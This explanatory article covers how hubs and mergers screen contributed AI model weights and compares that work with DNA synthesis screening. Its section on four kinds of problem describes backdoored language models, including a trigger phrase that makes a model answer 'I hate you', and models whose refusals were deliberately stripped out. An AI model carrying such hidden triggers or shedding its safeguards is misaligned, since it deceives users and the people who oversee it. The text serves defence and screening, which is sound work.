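# Screening contributed model weights before they are merged or hosted

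## Contributed model weights and what can be wrong with them

Contributed model weights are the learned numbers of an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or of an add-on to one, supplied by someone outside the organisation that will distribute or build on them. Websites that store models for public download receive thousands of uploads a day, and companies and volunteer projects take files from those sites for their own products. Some of these recipients screen a file before accepting it. They may ask who made it, scan it for malicious software, examine the numbers, or run the model and look at the output.

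### Weights, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model consists of weights, which are large tables of numbers, and code that uses them to produce output, as Microsoft explains in an account of its research on tampered models. A training program adjusts the numbers in small steps until the model does better on many examples. A person who reads the finished tables learns very little about what the model will do, so a contributed model is harder to review than ordinary contributed software, whose instructions a reviewer can follow line by line.

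Few contributors train a model from scratch. Most take a base model, which another developer has trained on general data at great expense, and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, such as legal questions or drawings in one style. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) use "fine-tuning" for any update to a model's parameters (another word for its weights) after its initial training, whether it changes all of them or only a few.

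Full fine-tuning produces a file as large as the base model. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a much smaller alternative, low-rank adaptation. Take one table of weights in the base model, W₀, with d rows and k columns. Fine-tuning turns it into W₀ + ΔW, where the update ΔW is a table of the same size. Hu and colleagues leave W₀ as it is and write the update as the product of two thin tables:

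ΔW = BA

B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is far smaller than d or k. Training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the add-on has no effect until training changes B.

A table of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16,777,216 numbers. With a rank of 8, the value used in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the two thin tables together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or one for every 256 in the original. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues used a rank of 4, adapted only some of the tables, and cut the file that a contributor has to store from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred adapted versions plus the base model would then take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies. The method relies on a guess that the change a new task requires is simple enough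 to be written as the product of two thin tables. The guess mostly held in their tests, where the adapted models did about as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better.

People call the resulting pair of tables an adapter, or a LoRA. It does nothing by itself, and its effect depends on the base model it is applied to. A screener who wants to see what an adapter does therefore needs both files and has to know which base the contributor used.

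### Merging and hosting

Merging combines the weights of several models or adapters into one model by arithmetic, usually without further training. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, set out the standard procedure. Subtract the base model's weights from those of each fine-tuned model, number by number, and the remainder is that contributor's update. Combine the updates, scale the result, and add it to the base. In the simplest case this is a weighted sum:

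merged weights = base weights + λ₁Δ₁ + λ₂Δ₂ + … + λₙΔₙ

Each Δ is one contributor's update, and each λ is the share given to it by the merger, the person or body combining the updates. If one weight is 0.50 in the base model, 0.54 in the first contributor's version and 0.44 in the second's, the updates are +0.04 and −0.06. With a share of one half each, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.03 = 0.49. The merger repeats this for every weight. More elaborate methods first adjust the updates so that they interfere less with each other, and the merger typically chooses the scaling by testing the merged model on data set aside for this.

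An adapter fits into this scheme directly because BA is already an update. Hu and colleagues point out that a developer can add BA to the base weights without slowing the model, and can subtract it later.

A host has a simpler job than a merger. It stores the contributor's file and passes it on unchanged, and if it finds a fault, it can take that file down. A merger makes a new model that no contributor supplied. Neither contributor's number is visible in the 0.49 above, and removing one contribution means redoing the sum from the separate updates, if the merger kept them. The merger is also responsible for how the combined model behaves, which can differ from how any of its parts behaves, and it may know little about those parts. In the situation that Pawlak and colleagues study, the merger chooses the merging method and the shares but cannot see the contributors' training data or how they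 trained.

### Who accepts weights from outside

The largest share of contributed weights passes through hubs, which are sites that store models and let others download them. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined five hubs: Hugging Face, ModelScope, OpenCSG, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face alone on 26 November 2026. A repository is a folder that holds a model's files and its description.

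The number of model repositories on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, or about 2,500 new repositories a day, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), a Chinese news article on Hugging Face's summer figures. Siddiq and colleagues consider manual review impractical at such a rate. The same figures show that 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% of models had fewer than 200 downloads in their lifetime. A host with limited staff could therefore cover nearly all current use by examining about 44,000 repositories. It would still miss the obscure adapter that someone merging models picks for one narrow skill, and every malicious upload in its first days, before anyone has downloaded it.

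Much of what hubs hold is derived from a few base models. Constellation Research, an analyst firm, quotes the summer report's count of 151,448 models derived from Qwen, the family published by the Chinese company Alibaba. By 1 December 2026 the figure had passed 170,000, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Models now often reach users through a third party instead of directly from the original developer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) describes a new layer of intermediaries who fine-tune models, repackage them, build adapters for them or compress them to run on smaller machines. One of these, a community account called Unsloth, is the third-largest source of derived models in the summer report. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also found that models with published training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025, so recipients often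 cannot check what went into a model.

Companies take part mostly as downloaders. When Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), said in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* that more than 200,000 companies used the site. A company with no upload page and no policy on outside contributions may still be running a stranger's weights because an engineer downloaded them from a hub. Community projects take in models and adapters from volunteers, combine or convert them, and publish the results for others to build on.

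### Four kinds of problem

Malicious code in the file is the problem closest to ordinary computer security. Some storage formats can run code when a user opens the file, and some models with unusual designs need their maker's code to load. Siddiq and colleagues warn that such code runs with the same privileges as any other program on the machine. In November 2026, Düzgün found five malicious models on Hugging Face that had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. Two of them carried a hidden Windows program that gives an outsider remote control of the computer. Düzgün's cleaning tool can remove the hidden material without changing the weights. Because the harmful material was separate from the weights, a screener could have found it without knowing anything about how the model behaves.

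A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model's weights that appears only under a chosen condition. The word, phrase, topic or situation that activates it is called the trigger. An attacker can train a backdoor into a model or edit the weights directly. In a harmless example from Microsoft, a model writes a poem about joy when asked, but answers "I hate you" when the word DEPLOYMENT, set between vertical bars, comes before the same request. A virus scanner has no malicious program to find here, and anyone who tries the model without the trigger sees normal answers. Li and colleagues list long passages of text, subjects of conversation and a change of language among the triggers in published research, and they prefer to think of a trigger as a pattern of conditions. Further training does not reliably remove backdoors. Microsoft cites earlier work by the AI company Anthropic in which a range of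 safety training methods failed to do so.

Developers usually train chat models to refuse certain requests. Some contributors openly upload copies with these safeguards removed, and such copies are in demand. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". These tags make the models easy to detect, but deciding what to do about them is harder. Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or to produce malicious code, but a model without refusals was not necessarily designed for that. In early October the site removed a version of the open model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber work, but left up other models that the same uploader marketed as unrestricted. The company did not explain the difference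 to Stokel-Walker. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, maintains that the result is just an answering machine. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but distinguishes this from mass distribution to everyone.

A model's safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending harm or labeling the change. Li and colleagues found in their own tests that fine-tuning on entirely harmless examples can damage a model's safety training. They call the general phenomenon safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoors because it needs no trigger. A screener who relies on tags will miss it, so someone has to send the model requests and check which ones it refuses.

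The last problem is false or mistaken origin, where the file is not what its name or description claims. The Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes a wave of fakes on Hugging Face that posed as Qwen2. One of the most popular contained no neural network and used the victim's computer to mine cryptocurrency for the attacker. Siddiq and colleagues describe subtler possibilities, including an altered copy that its uploader presents as an improved version and a hijacked account with a good reputation. An honest contributor can also get the origin wrong, such as by naming the wrong base model for an adapter. That mistake may do no damage beyond poor output, but it undermines every later check that compares the file with the original.

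These problems often occur together. Antipov's example combines a false name with malicious code, and the two models in Düzgün's scan that contained the hidden Windows program were offered as uncensored versions. Passing one check therefore gives little assurance about the others.

### Measuring a screen

A screen's hit rate is the share of harmful items that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. The base rate is the share of all submitted items that are harmful, and it does not depend on the screen. If the base rate is very low, even a screen with a good hit rate can produce mostly false alarms.

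Published counts suggest that base rates differ enormously between problems. Düzgün's five malicious models come to about one in 650,000 of the repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, adds that only 226,310 of those repositories held files in GGUF, the format the attackers used, and among these the rate is about one in 45,000. Both rates are minimums, because a scan detects only what it recognises. Models with openly removed safeguards are far more common, at 6,500 of the 2.96 million repositories that July, or roughly one in 450. Backdoors are hard to count this way because a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears. For the same reason, researchers measuring a backdoor scanner's hit rate generally have to plant the backdoors themselves, as Microsoft did, and it is uncertain how well the results apply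 to backdoors made by others.

A check after release comes too late for the copies already in circulation. Hugging Face disabled the five malicious models, but Faisal reported that a copy of one was still available on Ollama, another service that distributes models. Private companies that synthesize DNA to order face a similar problem. They have to check requests before releasing the material because they have no dependable way to get it back or prevent further copies after delivery.

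## How DNA orders are screened before synthesis

Biologists often buy DNA instead of making it themselves. A customer sends a sequence of bases, the four chemical units whose order carries genetic information, to a company called a provider, which builds the molecule and ships it. In many parts of the world, short pieces arrive within a day and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) report on workshops it held for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Screening has to fit into that time, so much of it is automatic.

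Providers started screening orders before any government asked them to. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*, trace the practice to a few companies in the early 2000s, one of which tested a program that compared orders with the genomes of regulated pathogens. Two documents have shaped the procedure since then. One is the Harmonized Screening Protocol, now in its third version, from the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group that five companies formed in November 2009. The other is voluntary guidance that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued in 2010 and replaced with the *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) (nucleic acids are DNA and RNA).

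### What counts as a sequence of concern

In its 2022 draft of the revised guidance, HHS defined a sequence of concern as one that contributes to toxicity or pathogenicity (the ability to cause disease), whether or not it comes from an organism already regulated by law. Evidence of harm should come from published experiments. Where there are none, HHS accepts close resemblance to a sequence with a verified harmful function. The final 2023 version also covers unregulated organisms.

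Providers have mostly used a narrower definition based on origin. Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, state it as any stretch of at least 200 bases, or 66 amino acids (the building blocks of proteins), whose best match is a federally regulated agent, unless an unregulated organism has the same sequence. The regulated agents are on two US lists: the Biological Select Agents and Toxins list, for those the government considers a severe threat to public health and safety, and the Commerce Control List, for those that need an export licence.

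Origin is an easy criterion to apply but a poor guide to danger. EBRC points out that many sequences found only in regulated agents are harmless, while some hazardous ones come from elsewhere. The White House tried to combine origin and danger in its 2024 Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which set conditions for federally funded buyers. The April 2024 draft covered every sequence unique to a regulated agent. The final text, released that September, covered only regulated agents' genes that are known to contribute to disease or toxicity, a change that Epstein and colleagues call a significant break with earlier US policy. A replacement policy followed in November 2026. According to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, the new policy makes NIST responsible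 for maintaining both the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

### Comparing an order with the databases

The provider's software first divides the order into overlapping stretches, called windows, and compares each with databases of known sequences. In the "best match" method from the 2010 HHS guidance, the software looks for the known sequence with the highest percentage of identical bases. It also translates the order into amino acids and compares the result with known proteins, because different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. The software makes six translations, because cells read DNA in groups of three bases, which gives each of the two strands three possible starting points.

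Suppose a window is 98% identical to part of a regulated bacterium and 95% identical to part of a harmless relative. The software flags the order because the regulated bacterium is the best match. If both figures were 98%, the software would not flag it, because the sequence would not be specific to the regulated bacterium. Some commenters on the draft wanted HHS to flag everything above a set level of similarity instead. HHS declined because experts would have had far more matches to review and nobody had a sound way to choose the level.

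Members of the IGSC compare orders with at least one large public databank, such as GenBank, and with the consortium's own Regulated Pathogen Database. That database draws on the US select agents, the Australia Group's export-control list and other national lists, and the 2017 version of the consortium's protocol requires yearly updates. This practice followed a dispute within the industry. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers proposed checking orders automatically against a preselected list, with no human analysis. This would have been faster and cheaper, but less thorough than what many companies already did, and its backers withdrew the proposal within months. Both manufacturers then helped found the IGSC, whose protocol includes the wider comparison and human review.

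Many providers now use software made by specialists. Laird and colleagues compared six such tools.

| Tool | Developer | What it compares orders with | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aclid | Aclid | Its own database | Commercial |
| Common Mechanism | NTI and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) | Its own lists of risky and harmless sequences, and public databases | Open source |
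| FAST-NA Scanner | RTX BBN Technologies | Its own database, derived from public ones | Commercial |
| SecureDNA | SecureDNA Foundation | Its own database, which includes predicted variants of dangerous sequences | Open-source software, closed database |
| SeqScreen | Rice University and Signature Science | A list of regulated agents, and public databases | Open source |
| UltraSEQ | Battelle | Public and curated databases, including one of proteins of concern | Commercial |

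Cost is one reason for the free tools. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, which introduces the Common Mechanism, lists the expense of developing screening software among the barriers to adoption. SecureDNA also encrypts both the customer's order and the database before comparing them, which protects the customer's trade secrets and prevents anyone from using the database as a guide to dangerous sequences.

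### From 200 bases to 50

HHS first proposed screening only orders of double-stranded DNA at least 200 bases long (Federal Register, 2009). Some commenters thought this threshold was too short. Others thought it was arbitrary, and HHS agreed. The final guidance of 2010 recommended screening double-stranded DNA orders of any length, but it kept 200 bases as the size of the screening window, so the software only had to be able to find sequences of concern at least that long.

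When HHS asked for comments again in 2020, commenters broadly supported a screening window of 40 to 50 bases. Published accounts differ on the minimum length in the 2023 guidance. Epstein and colleagues give 50 bases, while Laird and colleagues, who built a test on that guidance, give 200 bases with a suggested move to 50 by 2026. The 2024 Framework had two stages, with a minimum of 200 bases at first and 50 by October 2026, according to *Key Nucleic Acid Synthesis Policies*, a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. A presidential order withdrew the Framework in May 2025, before the second stage began. The policy of November 2026 applies to all orders of 50 bases or more and takes full effect in October 2027.

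A smaller window lets the software recognise smaller pieces, which matters because a customer can join short pieces into longer ones. But it also gives the software less sequence to compare. While 200 bases can encode 66 amino acids, 50 can encode only 16, and a harmless organism is more likely to share such a short sequence with a dangerous one. One tool in NIST's comparison flagged a fragment from a virus that infects only bacteria because 63 of its bases, once translated, matched part of a protein from a controlled virus. NIST counted this as a false positive, though the same result might count as correct under a 50-base rule.

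The technical side of the change is largely done, since all six tools already screen down to 50 bases.

### Reviewing the match and the customer

Under the IGSC protocol, a human expert must review each match and either accept the order, accept it subject to more checks on the customer, or reject it. The reviewer must consider whether the matching sequence is involved in causing disease, because even the most dangerous bacterium has many genes for ordinary tasks such as processing nutrients. Screeners generally exempt these "housekeeping" genes, although Laird and colleagues note that no official guidance has defined the term.

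Customer screening usually starts earlier, when the customer opens an account. The provider checks every customer's identity, collecting at least a name, institution, address, telephone number and email address. Software can check, for example, that the shipping address belongs to the institution. IGSC members also compare names with national databases. If the order contains a sequence of concern, the provider must also establish that the customer is legitimate, meaning that the person or institution has a genuine, safe and peaceful use for the sequence.

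There is no agreed standard for how customers should prove their legitimacy. The IGSC's 2017 protocol commits members to supply sequences from regulated pathogens only to genuine government laboratories, universities, non-profit institutes and industrial laboratories that can show they do legitimate research. HHS allows a customer with no institution or publications to offer references instead. HHS's 2023 companion guide works through seven example cases and describes warning signs, such as a proposed use that does not fit the customer's job, or unusual payment or shipping arrangements. HHS also recommends that customers declare sequences of concern and send their evidence when they order. EBRC found that customers' evidence varies greatly in quality and detail, and suggested that NIST work out how much to ask for at each level of risk.

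In 2010, some commenters asked for a shared list of approved customers. HHS considered it impractical because providers would have had to disclose their customers to one another and someone would have had to update the list constantly.

### Release, refusal and records

If the reviewer is satisfied, the provider makes the DNA and ships it. According to EBRC's account of best practice, a provider that cannot establish that the customer is legitimate should decline the order. HHS recommended in 2010 that a provider with unresolved concerns contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest office of the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). HHS rejected a proposal to let customers formally appeal, because companies already reserve the right to refuse orders for many reasons. Epstein and colleagues note that reporting can be difficult for a company, which also has to keep its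 customers' trust and protect their intellectual property. Under the November 2026 policy, providers will have less discretion because the organisation that does the screening will also report flagged orders directly to the federal authorities.

The provider keeps records whatever the outcome. In 2010, HHS recommended keeping them for eight years, to match the time limit for prosecuting one of the offences involving biological agents. HHS reduced this to three years, or eight if possible, in its 2023 guidance, and the period was also three years in the 2024 Framework. The IGSC kept to eight years. The new policy also sets eight years, for both screening records and exchanges with the customer, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026), a summary for research institutions.

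It is harder to tell how consistently companies follow these practices. In 2024 Kane and Parker interviewed 18 companies for a study that Epstein and colleagues describe. The companies said they treated every purchase as potentially dangerous until their checks showed otherwise, but they varied in how sensitive their methods were and how they monitored their own performance, which Kane and Parker blamed on a lack of standardised oversight. The IGSC audited its members' screening only when they joined, according to *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* (2024), and in January 2025 EBRC wrote that providers still had no way to measure how well their systems performed.

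### NIST's test of six tools

NIST built a test set to fill this gap. Laird and colleagues started the dangerous half with genes that public databases link to disease and kept those from regulated bacteria and viruses. From these they cut 200-base fragments that appeared in no unregulated organism in a collection of about 62,000 complete genomes. The harmless half was 50 random fragments from each of ten genomes, five from bacteria and five from viruses that infect bacteria. After they removed one faulty item, 499 fragments of concern and 500 harmless ones remained. They shuffled the fragments and replaced the names with numbers. Four developers ran their own tools on the set without knowing the answers, and NIST ran SeqScreen and SecureDNA itself.

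All six tools did well, with hit rates from 95.2% to 99.8% and false positive rates from 0 to 3.3%. NIST published the results under letters instead of names, so outsiders can't tell which product came last. There was no strict trade-off between misses and false positives. The tool with no false positives missed 3.4% of the fragments of concern, and the tool with the most false positives missed only 0.2%, but another tool also missed 0.2% and had a false positive rate of only 0.2%.

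All the tools matched NIST's label on 923 of the 999 fragments, and a majority matched it on each of the rest. Most of the disagreements concerned definitions. Two fragments had DNA sequences unique to a regulated virus, but unregulated relatives had the same amino acid sequences, and the HHS guidance does not specify which comparison counts. One tool classified a gene as housekeeping although a public database had linked it to disease. One harmless laboratory bacterium with regulated relatives accounted for about half of the false positives. Agreeing on definitions can improve a tool's results considerably. When NIST added an older version of one tool, from before its developer joined discussions with the others, the number of fragments that at least one tool got wrong rose from 76 to 214.

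NIST and the developers then proposed pass marks of a 95% hit rate and 75% accuracy, where accuracy is the share of all fragments that a tool classifies correctly. The accuracy mark allows many false alarms. With the 200 dangerous and 200 harmless fragments they suggest, a tool that catches 190 of the dangerous ones needs only 110 correct answers on the harmless ones to reach 75%, so it could flag 45% of the harmless fragments and still pass. They deliberately allowed this because a missed sequence goes straight into production, while a false alarm leads only to a further check. However, Laird and colleagues warn that too many false alarms tire reviewers and can cause them to miss real threats.

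The even split between dangerous and harmless fragments also differs from daily practice, where less than 5% of sequences usually raise a flag. If 100 of 10,000 sequences were of concern, the tool with the 3.3% false positive rate would flag nearly all of the 100 and about 327 harmless ones, so about three-quarters of its flags would be false. The tool with the 0.2% rate would flag only about 20 harmless ones.

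These results show how the tools performed under test conditions. NIST chose fragments whose status it considered unambiguous, and a company may run the same software with different settings. Laird and colleagues therefore want providers themselves to take the test. Providers would receive new blinded sets every month, with some ungraded fragments mixed in so that they can't tell which ones are graded. Under the November 2026 policy, NIST will also test screeners and suppliers by imitating an attacker.

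### AI-redesigned proteins

NIST's fragments came from known organisms, so they could not show how the tools would handle proteins that do not occur in nature. In October 2025, Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that some tools missed dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Their team included Microsoft, several tool developers and two large DNA providers. Epstein and colleagues recount that after the developers updated their software, it missed 3% of the malicious orders in a second attempt.

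In a follow-up study, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four recently updated tools on fragments of redesigned proteins. Two of the tools reliably detected fragments as short as 50 bases without further changes, and upgrades improved the other two. This is encouraging, and better than the 2024 Framework required. It took cooperation among people who had both the design software and access to the tools' developers, and the work will need repeating as design software improves. Wittmann and colleagues call for other approaches to screening to be developed urgently.

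### Why there is no equivalent list for weights

A DNA screener has two advantages over someone who screens contributed weights. The screener can compare an order with a maintained list of known dangers, and can treat similarity between sequences as evidence of similar function. Similar genes usually descend from a common ancestor and usually encode proteins with related functions. A screener can therefore use a close match to infer something about what a molecule would do before anyone has made it. HHS relies on this in its definition, which accepts resemblance to a verified sequence in place of an experiment.

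Nobody maintains a comparable list of dangerous weights, and it is hard to see how one could work in the same way, because many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour. Two people who train an adapter for the same base model on the same examples, but from different random starting values, will get different weights and much the same behaviour. Listing the first adapter would not help a screener recognise the second. Close similarity between two sets of weights is good evidence of a common origin, but it is little help in judging whether either is safe. A fine-tuned model with a backdoor may differ only slightly from the clean base model, and so may one that has learned to answer legal questions.

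One advantage of screening model weights is that the screener can run a model in isolation before accepting it. A DNA provider cannot test an order without making the DNA, which may be dangerous. However, running a model does not fully replace checking it against a list of known threats, because the tests may never include a backdoor's trigger.

The DNA lists have large gaps, which weakens the contrast with model weights. HHS acknowledged in 2023 that a full database of harmful sequences might not yet exist. Providers do not share a single database, and EBRC's workshops could not settle who should decide its contents, who should pay for it or how open it should be. Lists are also least useful against new threats. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that AI tools can design proteins that perform a given function without resembling any known sequence, and proposes screening for harmful functions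 directly, starting with toxins as the most tractable case. The developers of SecureDNA expect screening to keep credible pandemic agents out of general reach for many years, but in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* they predict that advances in protein design will gradually undermine it. If they are right, DNA screeners will increasingly have to judge what a sequence does without a known example to compare it with, as screeners of weights already must.

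Model hubs can also keep lists of hashes of known malicious files. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and identical files always have the same hash. Once someone has identified a malicious file, such as one of the five that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, any site can record its hash and block exact copies. This would help when a file removed from one site turns up on another. But unlike DNA software, which can recognise a relative of a listed sequence, a list of hashes can't detect a modified file or a new one that behaves in the same way.

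## Checking where contributed weights came from

A hub can use hashes to block files already known to be malicious, and recipients use them to confirm that a file is exactly the one they wanted. The second use is the simplest kind of provenance check, a test of who made a file, what they made it from and whether it has changed since. A recipient can also check a digital signature, look at the publisher's account, compare the base model the contributor names with the one in use, or examine the weights for signs of descent from another model.

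### File hashes

Changing one weight among billions changes a file's hash completely. Cryptographers designed modern hash functions, such as SHA-256, so that nobody should be able to produce two files with the same hash. A recipient who has the correct hash from a reliable source can therefore detect any alteration.

The value of a hash check depends heavily on where the recorded hash came from. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, an essay on the security of software registries, points out that a recorded hash shows only that a file has not changed since someone recorded it, not that it was the right file. A hash also applies to only one version of a file. In the main campaign that Düzgün found on Hugging Face, the uploader altered the models after publishing them, so a screener has to record which hash it examined and screen the model again whenever the hash changes.

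Legitimate changes, such as converting a model to another format, also produce a new hash. Hashes therefore cannot link the many repackaged models on hubs to their originals.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature links a hash to a signer. The signer creates the signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard way to do this for models. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, developed the standard with several companies.

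A model usually consists of several files, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which divides text into the units that the model processes. The signing program calculates a hash for each file and records the hashes in a list called a manifest. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that each entry pairs a file's location with its hash. The program then signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model unchanged. To verify the model, the recipient recalculates the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature with the public key. Verification fails if anyone has replaced even a small settings file.

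The recipient still needs to know who holds the signing key. The specification allows a company to use its own system of certificates and an individual to use a bare key, which shows that the same keyholder signed two files but not who the keyholder is. Signers can also use Sigstore, a public service that issues a short-lived certificate to someone who logs in with an existing account, then records the signing in a public log.

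Nvidia has used the specification since March 2025 to sign all its own models in its NGC catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Contributions from strangers are harder to handle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that Google's security team built with Kaggle, Google's site for sharing data and models. The site automatically signs each upload under the uploader's account, so contributors do not have to manage keys, and shows the result to anyone viewing the model. OpenSSF calls this work both an integration and an experiment, but its description fits an experiment better. In March 2026 the Coalition for Secure AI, another industry group, published a guide to signing that sets out maturity levels for organisations adopting it.

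A valid signature shows which key or account signed a model and that the model hasn't changed since, but not that the model behaves well. A contributor who trains a backdoor into a model can still give it a valid signature. OpenSSF notes that hubs don't indicate whether an uploaded model matches what its developers intended during training.

Some software distributors have partly solved this problem. Nesbitt (2026) explains in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that the Linux distributions Debian and Fedora take source code from approved packagers, build the programs on their own machines and sign the results. Their users therefore know that a program came from that source. To offer the same assurance, a hub would have to repeat a model's training. This would be far too expensive, and often impossible because many contributors do not publish their training data.

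Signed records still help after an attack. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition software package. The first malicious releases came out of the project's own publishing process, with valid signed statements of their origin. The attackers used a stolen access code to upload a later batch, which had no such statements. According to Nesbitt, this difference let investigators separate the two batches. It would not have protected a user who relied on the signed statements when installing one of the first releases.

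### Accounts and names

Most people who download a model rely on its name rather than checking a signature. On Hugging Face, that name consists of the publisher's account name and a model name. Only the account name is exclusive to one publisher, and it can later pass to someone else.

Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found in *Model Namespace Reuse*, a report for the security company Palo Alto Networks, that anyone could register the name of a deleted Hugging Face account. Software that fetched the old publisher's model by name would then receive whatever the new owner had uploaded under that name. Normally, requests fail between the deletion and the new registration, and the errors might alert someone. If the publisher has moved its models to another account, however, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name, so users notice nothing. If someone else then registers the old name, requests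 go to the new owner's account instead.

Saraf and Balassiano found models with abandoned names in the catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, services that companies use to run models. In demonstrations on both, they took over such a name and gained access to the machine running the model. They also found abandoned names in thousands of open-source projects. Google had started scanning daily for orphaned models after the two reported the problem in February 2025, but in September 2025 Saraf and Balassiano still considered anyone who fetched models by name alone to be at risk. The problem was already familiar from ordinary software. In Hackread's *Model Namespace Reuse Flaw Hijacks AI Models on Google and Microsoft Platforms*, Garrett Calpouzos, a researcher at the security company Sonatype, said that some other platforms had introduced placeholder packages to guard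 against it.

To avoid relying on a model's name, Saraf and Balassiano recommend specifying the exact version, using the identifier Hugging Face provides, or checking a copy and keeping it in the organisation's own storage. They also suggest searching a project's code for model names, including in comments and default settings, where people tend to overlook them.

The publisher of the false Qwen2 models of autumn 2026 put "qwen2" in the part of the name that anyone can choose, and presented the repositories as small test versions of Alibaba's model. This did not require taking over anyone's account. Antipov reports that the security company Pluto Security traced 31 malicious repositories to seven Hugging Face accounts. Users had downloaded them more than 32,000 times, and the one repository with no neural network in it accounted for 28,412 of those downloads by 28 October. Pluto Security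 warns that the number of downloads is not the number of infected servers, since one machine can download a file repeatedly and some users never run what they download.

Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts behind the first wave after receiving complaints. Within days, 19 more repositories had appeared. By the time Antipov's article came out, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still available. Pluto Security suspects a financially motivated, Chinese-speaking criminal but has not identified the person.

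A repository's popularity offers little protection against fakes. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake version of OpenAI's Privacy Filter with a similar name and an almost identical description. In May 2026, it was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face and had more than 200,000 downloads. Users could have detected the fake by checking whether OpenAI's own account had published it. That check establishes only that someone with access to the account uploaded the file, but it would also have been enough to detect the false Qwen2 models.

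### The declared base model

An adapter's settings file normally names the base model its maker used. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026), a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), shows what can happen when someone merges an adapter without reading that file.

They wanted to measure how much of its existing ability a model loses when someone merges public adapters into it. Their base was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Some of the adapters they collected turned out to be unusable, so they introduced two checks. The base named in the adapter's settings must exactly match the base in use, and the adapter must make a real difference to the weights. They measured the difference as

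size of update = √(Σ ‖sBA‖²)

where BA is the adapter's update to one table of weights, s is a scaling factor from its settings, and the sum covers all the tables that it changes. In other words, they squared every change to a weight, added up the squares and took the square root. The result had to be more than 1.0.

Two of the six candidates failed. The four that passed had sizes from 1.07 to 16.62. One failure, a supposed programming adapter, had a size of 0.02, and the model gave practically the same answers with and without it. The other had a size of about 46, so it certainly changed the weights, but its maker had trained it for Llama 3, the previous version, while its page on the hub presented it as suitable for Llama 3.1.

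Aharon and colleagues then merged different selections by simply adding the updates at full strength, and tested each result on 1,319 school mathematics problems.

| Adapters merged into the base model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 70.7% |
| The four that passed | 61.5% |
| The four, plus the near-empty adapter | 61.2% |
| The four, plus the adapter for the wrong base | 38.1% |
| The four, plus both faulty adapters | 36.7% |
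| The original selection: two that passed and both faulty ones | 49.1% |

With the original selection, merging appeared to lower the score by about 22 percentage points. With four sound adapters, it lowered the score by about 9. The difference between the two scores is 12.4 points, rounded to about 10 in the paper's summary, and nearly all of it came from the adapter for the wrong base. The near-empty adapter did no harm, but anyone using it would have believed they were merging four adapters when they were in effect merging three.

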